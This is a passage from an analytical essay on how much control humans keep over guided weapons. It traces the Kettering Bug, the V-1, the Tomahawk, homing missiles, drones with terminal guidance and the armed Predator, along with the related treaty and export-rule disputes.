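| Kettering Bug (1918), V-1 (1944) | A direction and a distance | Holds the course and counts off the distance | Launch |
| Early land-attack Tomahawk | An exact place and a route | Checks its position and flies to the place | Launch |
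| Land-attack Tomahawk since 2004 | A place, which they can change during the flight | The same | Minutes before impact |
| Attack drone with terminal guidance | A target on a video screen | Follows the target if the radio link fails | Marking the target, or later if the link holds |
| Fire-and-forget missile | A particular target or group | Finds the target near the end of the flight and follows it | Launch |
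| Anti-ship Tomahawk of the 1980s | An area of sea where they expect an enemy ship | Searches the area and picks a ship | Launch |

### Flying a set course and distance

The Kettering Bug only had to fly straight and fall at the right moment. According to *RPAs*, a history published by the US Air Force (Mets, 2010), a gyroscope kept it on its heading and a counter recorded the engine's revolutions. At a set number, the mechanism cut the ignition and folded the wings. Most of the Bugs crashed because of faults in the launch, controls or engine, and the Army gave up in 1920. The US Navy had a similar project under Elmer Sperry, a pioneer of gyroscopic controls, but its budget shrank after the war and its officers doubted that a flying bomb could hit a ship.

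The German V-1 worked in much the same way. It had a gyroscope and a compass to hold its heading, and a small propeller on its nose turned a counter as it flew. When the count ran out, the V-1 dived.

Counters of this kind measure distance through the air, which differs from distance over the ground when the wind blows. A V-1 flying at 600 km/h needs 20 minutes to cover 200 kilometres. If the headwind is 30 km/h stronger than the crew expected, the V-1 comes down 10 kilometres short, and an unexpected crosswind of the same strength carries it 10 kilometres to one side. The crew had no control over the V-1 after launch and could not correct these errors. They could therefore aim at nothing smaller than a city, so the legal objection to the V-2 applies to the V-1 too. People in London could hear a V-1 coming, and British guns and fighters shot down many.

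### Comparing the ground with a map

The Tomahawk, which the US Navy declared ready for service in 1983, uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to estimate its position from its own movements. Errors in this estimate gradually add up, so the missile corrects them over chosen stretches of the route. A radar altimeter measures the height of the ground below, and a computer compares the result with a stored map.

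Suppose the altimeter records ground heights of 40, 55, 80 and 60 metres. One strip of the map shows 42, 54, 79 and 62 metres, a total difference of 6 metres. A strip half a kilometre to the east shows 60, 58, 50 and 45 metres, a total difference of 68 metres. The computer takes the location of the closest match as the missile's position and corrects the course. The method works only over uneven ground, because strips of flat ground all look alike.

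Half of the missiles guided this way land within about 80 metres of the aiming point, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles. That was accurate enough for the first version, which carried a nuclear warhead. A version with a conventional explosive warhead followed in 1986 and had to be more accurate. Near the target, a sensor takes images of the ground and the computer compares them with stored ones, so that half of these missiles land within about 10 metres. By the formula used earlier for the V-2, this raises the chance of landing within 20 metres from about 4 percent to 94 percent.

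The Navy fired 288 Tomahawks at Iraqi targets in 1991, with a reported hit rate of 85 percent. People had chosen each target and route in advance. Later versions also use satellite navigation.

Image matching confirms that the missile has reached the right building but doesn't show who is inside. At 880 km/h, a Tomahawk takes about 85 minutes to reach a target 1,250 kilometres away. Soldiers may have left the barracks by then, or a bus full of civilians may have stopped outside. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) note that people who launch such weapons may not know what is happening at the target just before impact. They have to rely on the type of target and the civilian harm they would generally expect at that location.

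### Searching for a ship

Terrain matching is useless over water, and ships move. The first anti-ship Tomahawk therefore had a radar in its nose. The crew launched it towards where they expected the target to be. Some distance before it got there, the missile began to weave from side to side while its receivers checked for enemy radar signals and its own radar searched for echoes. Once the radar locked on to a ship, the missile flew at it just above the waves.

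The missile had to search because the target could travel a long way during the flight. The think tank CSIS lists the missile's range as 460 kilometres, a flight of about 31 minutes at 880 km/h. A warship at 30 knots covers 29 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,600 square kilometres.

Scharre and Horowitz class this missile as a loitering munition, a weapon that people launch into an area to find and attack a given type of target. They contrast it with homing weapons, which people launch at a particular target. But a crew that fired at the expected position of an enemy cruiser did have a particular ship in mind, although another ship could be closer when the radar came on. People had chosen the area and the kind of target, and the missile's software determined which ship it would hit.

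The missile entered service on surface ships in 1982, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the Navy removed the last ones from its warships in 1994.

### What a two-way link restores

Since 2004 the Navy has had a Tomahawk that people can redirect in flight. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a page from the Navy command that buys its aircraft and missiles, describes a two-way satellite link that lets an operator switch the missile to any of 15 alternative targets stored before launch, or send it to any other coordinates. The missile can also circle over an area while it waits for a target and send back pictures from its camera.

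In a January 2015 test, the destroyer USS *Kidd* fired a Tomahawk on a planned route. A surveillance aircraft then reported a moving ship's position to a control centre in California, which relayed it to the missile, and the missile hit the ship, according to C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015). People had found and tracked the ship, so the missile did not have to search for one as its predecessor had. A newer anti-ship version keeps the two-way link. It also has its own sensor for the final approach, which reportedly includes an infrared camera, according to The War Zone's *Black Tomahawk Cruise Missile Seen for the First Time*.

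The link moves the last human decision from launch to minutes before impact. If a bus stops outside the barracks an hour into the flight, the attack can still be called off. Someone has to notice the bus, perhaps from a drone or another missile's camera, and reach an officer with the authority to change the target. The new order then has to reach the missile in time. The officer may be supervising several missiles at once, a task researchers have tested in experiments. A Tomahawk can circle to allow more time for the decision, until its fuel runs low. It cannot land, so calling off the attack means sending it to another target or to an empty stretch of ground or sea.

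The US has put a data link on the Tomahawk but refuses to put one on its ICBMs. An enemy who broke into the Tomahawk's link could divert a missile worth about $3.6 million and, in the worst case, send it somewhere harmful. That risk is serious, but deterrence does not depend on the Tomahawk.

The link also blurs a common distinction between drones and cruise missiles. Annis (2020), in *Drones and the Legality and Ethics of War*, writes that drones are not "fire and forget" systems like cruise missiles, because people can change a drone's mission and control its weapons. That was a fair contrast with the Tomahawk of 1991, but people can also change the newer missile's mission in flight. The remaining difference is that a drone's crew usually watches the target throughout, while the people who control a Tomahawk may see the target briefly or never.

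### Fire-and-forget weapons

A fire-and-forget weapon follows its target without further help from the person who fired it, and usually nobody can recall it. The German Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo of the Second World War was one of the first. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. A submarine crew fired it at a ship they had already found, so the microphones corrected their aim.

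Some modern missiles lock on to the target before launch, so the person firing can check what the missile has locked on to. Others lock on only after flying close to the target, because their sensors cannot reach it from the launcher. Fighter pilots often use this second type against distant aircraft. The pilot has no picture of the target and judges it by its radar track, speed, height and identification signals, as well as the wider situation. The missile flies to where the target should be, switches on its sensor, known as a seeker, and homes on an aircraft that fits its settings.

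Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has compared a homing missile to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect" (Lipton, 2023), although a handler can usually call the dog off.

Scharre and Horowitz consider that a person chose the target provided that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are those the person meant to attack. Military crews try to ensure this by choosing when and where to fire, and the short flight and narrow view of most homing weapons help. An American HARM missile, which homes on radar transmitters, flies for about four and a half minutes, so firing it without a known target would probably waste it. The Israeli Harpy also attacks radars but can stay up for more than two and a half hours, long enough to look for one that nobody knew about. It doesn't need a more advanced sensor to do this, because it can search for longer and over a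 wider area.

Ukraine has used the HARM against Russian air defences. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* calls such homing weapons deterministic, meaning they follow fixed rules and behave predictably. But a fixed rule such as "attack the strongest signal" gives a predictable result only if the crew knows which signals will be present.

Some weapons are designed to leave part of the choice of target to the seeker. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an American rocket meant to carry six small homing weapons up to 190 miles (about 300 kilometres). An officer would choose a group of armoured vehicles, and each homing weapon would pick one vehicle from the group. An ambulance that had joined the group would be at risk, even if the officer had correctly identified the group as military.

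Some critics argue that any weapon with a seeker selects its own target. Scharre and Horowitz reply that, by that definition, autonomous weapons would have existed for more than 70 years and the dispute would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". That is a good reason to keep a separate term for weapons that search widely, and US policy makes a similar distinction. But the critics have a point when more than one possible target is in view, because the seeker then determines which one the weapon hits.

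### A civilian ship sails into view

Suppose a destroyer fires a homing missile at an enemy frigate 100 kilometres away. The missile flies at 900 km/h towards the frigate's expected position, and its radar switches on 15 kilometres short of that point, 5 minutes and 40 seconds after launch. If the radar covers an angle of 30 degrees, its view extends about 4 kilometres to each side of the expected position.

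When the destroyer fires, a cargo ship is 7 kilometres to one side of the aiming point and heading towards it at 20 knots. By the time the missile's radar comes on, the cargo ship has covered 3.5 kilometres and is inside the radar's view. The frigate was crossing the missile's path at 30 knots but turned back just after the launch, so it is now more than 10 kilometres from where the crew expected it and well outside the view. The radar detects only the cargo ship, and the missile hits it.

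The crew chose the frigate, which would have been the only ship in view if both ships had behaved as the crew expected. Scharre and Horowitz define a weapon by what people intend it to engage, so the missile still counts as one whose target a person selected, even though nobody selected the ship it sank. The definition is useful for sorting weapons, but a weapon can meet it without a person having chosen what the weapon actually hits.

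Whether the crew broke the law of war would depend on what they did to avoid this. They needed to know about every ship within about 7.5 kilometres to either side of the aiming point, because the radar covered 4 kilometres and a cargo ship might travel another 3.5. They also needed to check for ships in front of and behind the frigate. A crew that fired into a busy shipping lane without looking would probably have broken the duty of precaution. If the crew had checked and found the sea empty, the sinking might be an accident rather than a crime.

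Several changes would make it less likely. If the destroyer fired from 30 kilometres away, the missile would fly for only a minute before its radar came on, and the cargo ship would move about 600 metres in that time, but the destroyer would be in more danger. A narrower radar view would exclude more bystanders but lose a dodging frigate more often. A two-way link would let someone redirect the missile if they saw the cargo ship coming. Better target recognition would also help. gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy* says that LRASM, a newer American anti-ship missile, is designed to pick out a specific ship within a group, but it gives no results from a crowded shipping lane, where that ability would matter most.

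Homing missiles have hit ships that nobody aimed at. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine pilots fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. The warships released chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that produce false radar echoes, and the missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies for the British force. Twelve people died. The cargo probably made the ship a lawful target, but the missiles' radar could not detect whether a target was lawful.

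### Finishing the attack after jamming

Small attack drones now use the same idea at much shorter range. Normally the pilot watches the drone's video and steers until it hits. The radio link is most likely to fail close to the target, because the drone descends behind trees and hills and soldiers often put jammers on the vehicles they want to protect. Without help, a drone that loses its link in the last few hundred metres usually misses.

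Terminal guidance is meant to fill this gap. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone records the marked patch of the picture, finds the closest match in each new video frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes this on earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, which people flew until the final dive but which could pursue a selected target after losing the link.

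*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, 2025) put the success rate of ordinary attack drones at 10 to 20 percent and that of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 percent. At those rates, a unit would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The figures are estimates from the war, and units may give their best drones to their best pilots, so the software may not account for the whole difference. A hit also means only that the drone struck what the pilot had marked, even if the pilot had misidentified it.

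A jammer near the target usually stops an attack by a drone without terminal guidance, but a drone with terminal guidance continues its attack, and the jammer only prevents the pilot from intervening. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a soldier climbs out of the marked vehicle with raised hands during that time, nobody can turn the drone away. The pilot can make no further decisions about the attack once the link fails, and may not be able to foresee when that will happen.

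The tracking software can also switch from one object to another. If a civilian car of similar shape and colour drives in front of the marked vehicle, or smoke hides the vehicle for a second, the closest match in the next frame may be the car. This is the same problem as with the cargo ship, but 18 seconds leave much less time for anyone to enter the view than a missile's flight of several minutes.

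In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, each drone could correct its course after losing the signal and use its own camera and software to identify and rank targets. Operators watching on screens made the final choice of which aircraft to hit.

### Drones that choose their own targets

Current technology allows a drone to find and attack a type of target without further orders. Michael Horowitz explained in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that engineers can train an image classifier on, say, Russian tanks and load it onto a munition that flies to an area and looks for them.

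Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has already used such a weapon, the V2U, since February 2025. Just Security reports that it works where jamming prevents radio control and that it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Russia has used the V2U in combat, but it is much less clear how often it has picked a target that no person had chosen. Ukrainian experts can examine the computer and camera of a crashed drone, but they may not be able to tell what instructions its crew loaded before launch or whether someone was controlling it in flight.

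The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states flatly that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, and gives Ukraine as its example. The group wants a treaty against such weapons, and its statement does not distinguish drones that choose among targets from drones that finish an attack on a marked target, a difference that is important for establishing who made the decision.

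Claims that a weapon acted autonomously can be hard to settle. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputed this and says an operator should carry out its precision strikes.

Users can restrict what a drone does by itself, so its abilities alone do not show whether a human authorises its attacks. Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the American company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether each one attacks.

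### Is an armed drone a cruise missile?

An unmanned aircraft that carries weapons over a long distance could be either a drone or a cruise missile. The difference mattered legally because the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, reproduced by the Arms Control Association, defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled "vehicle" that stays in the air by lift, like an aeroplane, for most of its flight. The treaty banned those that were launched from the ground and delivered weapons. In July 2014, after the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, the Russian Foreign Ministry replied that American armed drones fell under this definition, according to The Moscow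 Times' *Russia Shrugs Off U.S. Accusations of Nuclear Treaty Violation* (2014). Russia had first raised the matter more than a decade earlier.

The United States answered that "missile" means something that flies one way. Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) quotes a State Department statement that the Predator, the Reaper and other American armed drones are "two-way, reusable systems" outside the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* adds that a drone carries weapons but is not itself a weapon, and that it takes off and lands like an aircraft. It also suggests that a remotely piloted drone may not count as "unmanned", but this argument is weak because the State Department's own statement calls these drones unmanned.

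Read literally, the definition favours Russia. The treaty defines a ballistic missile as "a missile" with a certain kind of path, but a cruise missile only as a "vehicle". A Reaper fits that definition because it is an unmanned vehicle that flies on wings and delivers weapons. The later START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons closed this gap by defining a cruise missile as "a missile that is" unmanned and self-propelled, according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The American reading fits the ordinary meaning of "missile" better, and it is hard to believe that the negotiators of 1987 meant to ban reusable aircraft that barely existed.

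Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, more or less admitted this in October 2019. He said in TASS's *US refused to add corrections on UCAVs to INF Treaty* that Russia understood the difference perfectly well, but that the treaty's text covered drones and the United States had refused a protocol to exempt them. If his account is right, the Americans may have feared that accepting an exemption would imply that they needed one. The treaty had ended that August without an agreement on drones.

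The American test is whether the aircraft comes back, not who controls it. It would exclude a reusable drone that chose its own targets, but could cover a one-way attack drone with a range of 600 kilometres even if a pilot steered it by video until impact.

### Drones under the missile export rules

Drones and cruise missiles also share a set of export rules. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement founded in 1987, 35 countries now limit exports that could help others deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The regime covers drones, armed or not, but excludes crewed aircraft. Members should presume against exporting Category I systems, which include missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They have more freedom to export less capable systems, which fall into Category II.

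American manufacturers complained that they were losing the market to foreign competitors because of the rules. From 2017 onwards, the United States asked the other members to relax the rules for slower drones. In July 2020, without waiting for them, it changed its own policy to treat selected Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator and the Reaper among the drones affected. The Tomahawk, at 880 km/h, is too fast to qualify. But a speed limit is a rough way to tell drones from missiles, because the V-1 was slow enough to pass as a drone.

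On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters. According to Gordon (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, drones would count as aircraft like the F-16 rather than as missile systems. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. The Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines did not change, and other members may still read them as before.

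Opponents fear that buyers could turn drones into cruise missiles or use them to learn how to build such missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that two RAND studies played down this risk. It also cites a warning from Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, that exempting drones could make it easier to argue for exempting conventionally armed missiles. His concern seems more serious, since armies now routinely use both.

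The old classification remains in American law. In August 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to export many drones that can stay airborne for less than three hours. But it kept its missile-technology controls on drones under its authority that can fly 300 kilometres or more, according to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

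## The Predator: an unmanned aircraft with a crew on the ground

The Predator, one of the drones in the treaty dispute between Russia and the United States, began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft. The Californian company General Atomics first flew it in July 1994. It is about 8 metres long with a wingspan of 15 metres, and a small propeller engine drives it at around 150 km/h. The crew sit in a cabin on the ground and watch video from cameras under its nose.

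The Predator could stay in the air for almost 24 hours, according to *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* (Woods, 2015). Kenneth Israel, an Air Force general, told Woods that the enemy in the Balkans "used to just wait for our fighter pilots to leave" but could no longer do so.

### From camera to missile

In the Kosovo war of 1999, Predator crews found Serbian vehicles for other aircraft to attack. Controllers in Vicenza could see the Predator's video but the attacking pilots could not, so the controllers had to describe tanks and buildings over the radio. Whittle recounts in *Predator's Big Safari* (2011) that the Air Force gave its technicians three weeks to add a laser designator, which marks a target with a beam. On 2 June a Predator crew marked a building where a Serbian vehicle was hiding, and the pilot of an A-10 attack aircraft bombed it.

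General John Jumper, who had commanded the US air forces in Europe during that war, wanted the crew that found a target to be able to attack it. He announced on 1 May 2000 that he would arm the Predator, and in June he chose the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile that Army helicopters carried. It weighed only 98 pounds (44 kilograms), the Army had more than 11,000 of them, and it already homed in on laser light, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. The engineers first worried that firing one would make the Predator crash.

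State Department lawyers worried instead that an armed Predator would be a ground-launched cruise missile and so break the INF Treaty. Until the government settled this, the engineers could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft, so they took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and ran wires from the missile launcher to the computer in the fuselage.

According to the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism adviser at the White House, won the debate by arguing that the Predator had no warhead of its own and was designed to come back. The United States later gave Russia much the same answer. The Defense Department approved the project in December 2000.

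Clarke wanted to use the Predator to hunt for Osama bin Laden, whose organisation, al-Qaeda, had bombed two American embassies in 1998. In September 2000 an Air Force crew flying an unarmed Predator for the CIA twice saw a man near Kandahar whom analysts took to be bin Laden. The United States could have attacked him only with cruise missiles from submarines, and he might have left before a missile arrived. The second time, no submarine was in position. In Military Times' *Excerpt from Never Mind, We'll Do It Ourselves* (2021), a participant recalls watching the tall man on the screen and realising that nobody was going to fire.

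On 16 February 2001 the Air Force launched a Hellfire from a flying Predator for the first time. The CIA then paid for an adobe house in the Californian desert so testers could see whether the missile would kill someone indoors. It went straight through the wall and buried itself in the ground, and anyone who was not very close would probably have survived. Engineers began work on a version that would scatter more fragments.

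Another technician found a way to control the aircraft from the United States. He sent the signals through a satellite to a ground station in Europe and from there across the Atlantic by fibre-optic cable, so the crew no longer had to work from Germany, as they had in 2000. Another team still had to launch and land the aircraft in Uzbekistan, which borders Afghanistan.

### The first strikes

*How We Missed Mullah Omar* (Whittle, 2014) describes an armed Predator mission on 7 October 2001, the first night of the American war in Afghanistan. An Air Force captain and a sergeant on the CIA's campus in Virginia flew the aircraft to Kandahar. US officials watched a convoy they believed was carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from his home to another group of buildings. The crew fired at a vehicle outside and killed several men, probably his bodyguards, but Omar escaped.

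Accounts differ on who authorised this shot. Whittle says that General Tommy Franks ordered it as head of Central Command, which ran the war. But the two generals in charge of air strikes told Woods that they had known nothing about it until an unknown voice on the radio cleared the Predator to fire. They had F-16s with 1,000-pound bombs waiting nearby, and one was so angry that he threatened to stop the whole night's bombing. Franks later complained that Central Command, the Pentagon, the White House and the CIA had all been involved. According to The Intercept's *Six facts sudden justice new history drone war* (2015), nobody is exactly sure who gave the order. People were involved at every step of the strike, but they had not agreed on whose permission was needed to fire.

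On 4 February 2002 the CIA used a Predator to attack three men at Zhawar Kili, a former guerrilla base near Khost. The Nation's *A Brief History of Drones* (2012) describes this as the agency's first drone strike that did not support a military operation. One of the men was tall, and the others seemed to treat him with reverence, so some officials suspected he was bin Laden.

Relatives and local leaders told journalists that the dead were Daraz Khan, Jehangir Khan and Mir Ahmed, poor villagers who were gathering scrap metal from American bombs. A camel load sold for about 50 cents. The Nation identifies the tall man as Daraz Khan, who was six inches shorter than bin Laden, while Dawn's *US missile killed peasant, says report* (2002), citing The Washington Post, identifies him as Mir Ahmed.

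Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave the government's account eight days later in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2002). He said the operators had watched a group of 10 to 20 people, from which the three men had come, and had judged the three to be al-Qaeda from their behaviour, their equipment and information built up over weeks. An official told The Washington Times (2002) that the surveillance had lasted several hours, but that the picture was "not good enough to detect facial stuff".

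Soldiers who searched the site found credit card applications and airline schedules, according to AccessWDUN's *Pentagon says victims of missile strike probably `not innocents'* (2002). That is weak evidence, since fighters had used the base for years and could have left the papers behind. The Pentagon's spokeswoman called the men an appropriate target but admitted she did not yet know who they were. The villagers' account, which came with names, families and graves, seems better supported.

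### Who identifies, who authorises and who fires

Only two people operate the aircraft during a strike, but many more take part in the decision. Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an Air Force account, describes the procedure when troops on the ground need an attack. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* also describes the analysts, who watch the same video elsewhere and type what they see into a chat system.

| Person | Work | Part in the decision |
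|---|---|---|
| Sensor operator | Aims the cameras and the laser | Helps identify; guides the missile |
| Video analysts and intelligence coordinator | Interpret the pictures and pass reports to the crew | Help identify |
| Targeting specialist | Estimates the harm to civilians | Advises |
| Military lawyer | Checks the strike against the law of war | Advises |
| Ground commander | Confirms that the target is valid and seeks approval from the first one-star general above | Authorises, once the general approves |
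| Joint terminal attack controller | Gives the crew the plan and the clearance | Passes on the authorisation; can order a halt |
| Pilot | Commands the aircraft and pulls the trigger | Fires |

This takes a few minutes to several hours. For targets chosen in advance, staff at an air operations centre make most of the checks beforehand. Fighter and bomber crews follow the same procedure.

The people who identify a target can disagree with those who authorise the strike. In 2004 a Predator crew believed it had found bin Laden in Afghanistan, but someone above them called off the strike, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Book*. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a case in which an analyst in Indiana noticed that the supposed enemies were firing away from the Marines under attack, but Marines at a nearby base authorised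 the shot, which killed two Americans.

A clearance permits the pilot to fire but does not necessarily require it. In Britain's Reaper squadrons, which fly the Predator's larger successor, the pilot makes the final decision as captain, but any outside agency watching can call off an attack. In *Reaper Force*, a review of a book based on interviews with the crews, Mason adds that they work under a directive of zero civilian casualties.

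Air Force crews were also at the controls in the early CIA strikes, flying from a station beside a trailer hidden among trees on the agency's campus, but approval for these strikes worked differently. Rumsfeld said the CIA's armed Predators were an exception to Central Command's control because the agency had been flying them before the military arrived. When reporters asked whether the CIA could fire without military permission, he declined to answer, saying only that the Pentagon did not give other agencies their authority.

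The encyclopaedia article *2002 Marib airstrike* reports that President George W. Bush had signed a secret order on 17 September 2001 that let the CIA pursue and kill terrorists on its list on its own. Investigators can trace the approval for a military strike from the pilot to a particular general, but the public could not trace the approval for a CIA strike. Rumsfeld said of the Zhawar Kili strike that "a decision was made to fire the Hellfire missile", but did not say who made it.

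### One missile, from identification to impact

Clausen's *MQ-1 airstrike stops car bomb* describes a strike in Iraq that took less than two minutes to decide. A Predator crew was watching over some 800 soldiers when a vehicle appeared at the edge of the picture, driving towards the soldiers. The crew recognised its armour plates and covered wheels as signs of a car bomb and warned the troops.

The next step is normally to estimate civilian harm, which depends on the weapon, the buildings and the people nearby. Clausen does not mention an estimate, although the car had been driving through a town and its explosives produced a blast with a radius of 400 metres. The crew thought the car might reach the soldiers within a few minutes, so any estimate must have been hasty.

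The rest happened in short spoken calls. "Cleared hot" gave the crew permission to fire. "Lasing target" meant the sensor operator had the laser on the car, and "Rifle" meant the missile had been launched. Someone then called "25 seconds", the time to impact, and "Splash" when the missile hit. The car exploded about a mile from the soldiers, roughly a minute's drive. At that speed, the car would have covered nearly 700 metres while the missile was in the air.

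The Hellfire flies towards the laser light that the target reflects. It cannot recognise a car, so it lands wherever the sensor operator keeps the beam. In Clausen's *Inside look*, a 20-year-old sensor operator has to keep the beam on the target during his first strike with a delay of one and a half seconds. The car in the other story would have moved 40 metres in that time, so the sensor operator, like the operator of a remote gun, would have had to aim ahead or let software follow it.

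### Steering the missile away

The missile follows the laser, so the crew can also call off the attack by moving the beam. The controller orders the halt, and the sensor operator points the laser at a spot where an explosion will hurt nobody. British crews choose that spot before every attack. Diverting the missile wastes one of the two a Predator carries.

According to Geographical Imaginations' *I am a camera* (2013), former Predator sensor operator Brandon Bryant has said that the missile flies for 14 to 16 seconds and that the crew can divert it for about eight of them. If those eight seconds begin at launch, the crew cannot divert the missile in its last six to eight seconds of flight.

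A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A missile that accelerates sideways at a rate *a* for *t* seconds moves a distance of

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

Suppose the missile can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, and the safe spot is 200 metres to one side. The missile needs about 4.5 seconds to get there. The link adds 1.5 seconds and the operator takes perhaps one second to react, for a total of about 7 seconds. With 3 seconds left before impact, these delays leave only half a second for steering, and the missile moves 2.5 metres. The real figures depend on the missile and its height, but the last few seconds are always nearly useless because the distance the missile moves sideways grows with the square of the steering time.

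Government Executive's *The guilty conscience of a drone pilot who killed a child* (2012) repeats Bryant's account, from the German magazine Der Spiegel, of a strike on a mud house in northern Afghanistan. Seven seconds before impact, he could see nobody outside and could still have diverted the missile. Three seconds before impact, a child walked around the corner. After the explosion the crew asked in the chat whether it had been a child, and someone they did not know replied that it was a dog. This is one man's memory of a disputed event, but the timing is plausible, because a child running at 3 metres per second covers about 20 metres in seven seconds and the camera could not show what was behind the house.

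A missile fired from further away takes longer to reach its target, which gives the crew more time to change its mind but also gives people more time to walk into the blast. In Forces News' *Inside The Secretive World Of The RAF's Reaper Drones*, Peter Lee, who wrote *Reaper Force*, put the flight time at roughly 30 seconds for a British strike he watched.

### What the Predator shares with a cruise missile

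A Predator's crew may be 11,000 kilometres from the target. They can watch it for hours, mostly in infrared, which usually gives the clearest picture, according to a former sensor operator in The New Inquiry's *A Sensor, Darkly*. The last decision to attack comes when the pilot fires, but someone can still cancel the attack until about seven seconds before impact if the link holds.

The table compares this with the Tomahawk that people can redirect in flight.

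| | Tomahawk since 2004 | Predator with Hellfires |
|---|---|---|
| People aboard | None | None |
| Where the users are | Often over 1,000 km away | Up to 11,000 km away |
| View of the target | Brief or none | Hours, sometimes days |
| Usual target | A place | A person, vehicle or building |
| Last chance to cancel | Minutes before impact | About seven seconds before impact |
| After the attack | Destroyed | Flies home |

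Mets places the Predator, along with cruise missiles and ICBMs, in the long search for ways to strike precisely from a safe distance, but notes that the missiles use up their engines and guidance in a single shot. Because the Predator can return, a crew with doubts about an attack can hold fire and bring its missiles home, which nobody can do with a launched Tomahawk.

The most important difference is that the crew can keep watching the target. Before the Predator carried missiles, its crew had to pass on what they saw to pilots or cruise missile commanders, as CBS News explained in 2001, and the target could leave in the meantime. An armed Predator's crew can follow a person from a house to a road and attack there, without knowing in advance where that person will go.

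### Time for care, or a means of hunting

Defenders of armed drones say that long missions give crews time to be careful. A major quoted by Thompson says that crews can study a target in depth and make sure it is hostile. In *RPAS and the Ethical Landscape of Contemporary Conflict*, Tucker-Lowe, an RAF officer, compares the operator with a soldier who lays a mine. He thinks the operator can take more responsibility for the result, because the operator decides to kill much closer to the moment of killing and can tell people apart far better. The surveillance also protects soldiers. Smithsonian Magazine's *After a tragedy in 2002 special forces soldiers learned that armed drones* (2025) calls armed drones a combat necessity for troops on the ground.

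Critics see armed drones as a way to hunt people. The Nation argues that a missile strike starts with a chosen place, while drones linger and look for a human being to kill. The CIA's list extended beyond Afghanistan, and in 2002 the agency killed suspects in Yemen with a drone. Airwars describes a later CIA strike in Pakistan on Abu Khabab, an al-Qaeda weapons expert. A local militant commander said that the head of a seminary and some of his students also died, and the CIA reportedly apologised in private to Pakistan's prime minister. Abu Khabab was at least a named target, whereas the operators at Zhawar Kili did not know whom they were killing.

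Watching for longer can show that bystanders have left, but not a man's name or whom he works for. At Zhawar Kili, several hours of video gave the operators more behaviour to interpret but apparently did not correct their mistake. Operators also do not always have time to watch, as the car bomb shows.

Critics object partly to the policy of killing suspects far from a battlefield, which a government could also pursue with commandos or crewed aircraft. The Nation itself concedes that drones kill more selectively than many other weapons. But the Predator made the policy much easier to carry out. A commando raid puts soldiers in danger, and a cruise missile is of little use unless someone knows where the target will be when the missile arrives.

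On 10 June 2025 a British Reaper crew in Syria followed a man on a motorcycle and waited until no civilians were near before killing him, according to a Ministry of Defence statement reported by UK Defence Journal (2025). Both defenders and critics of remote strikes can cite this case, since the crew waited for civilians to be clear but also pursued the man in order to kill him. The ministry called him a known terrorist. That judgement must have rested on other intelligence, because the crew could not have learned it by watching him.

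## What military policy and international talks require of the human

A Reaper's crew choose the target and pull the trigger because engineers built the aircraft that way. No treaty settles whether a force may field a weapon that does both by itself, so the answer depends mainly on national policy. The most frequently cited policy is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department first issued it in 2012, and the latest public text took effect on 25 January 2023.

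### What Directive 3000.09 requires

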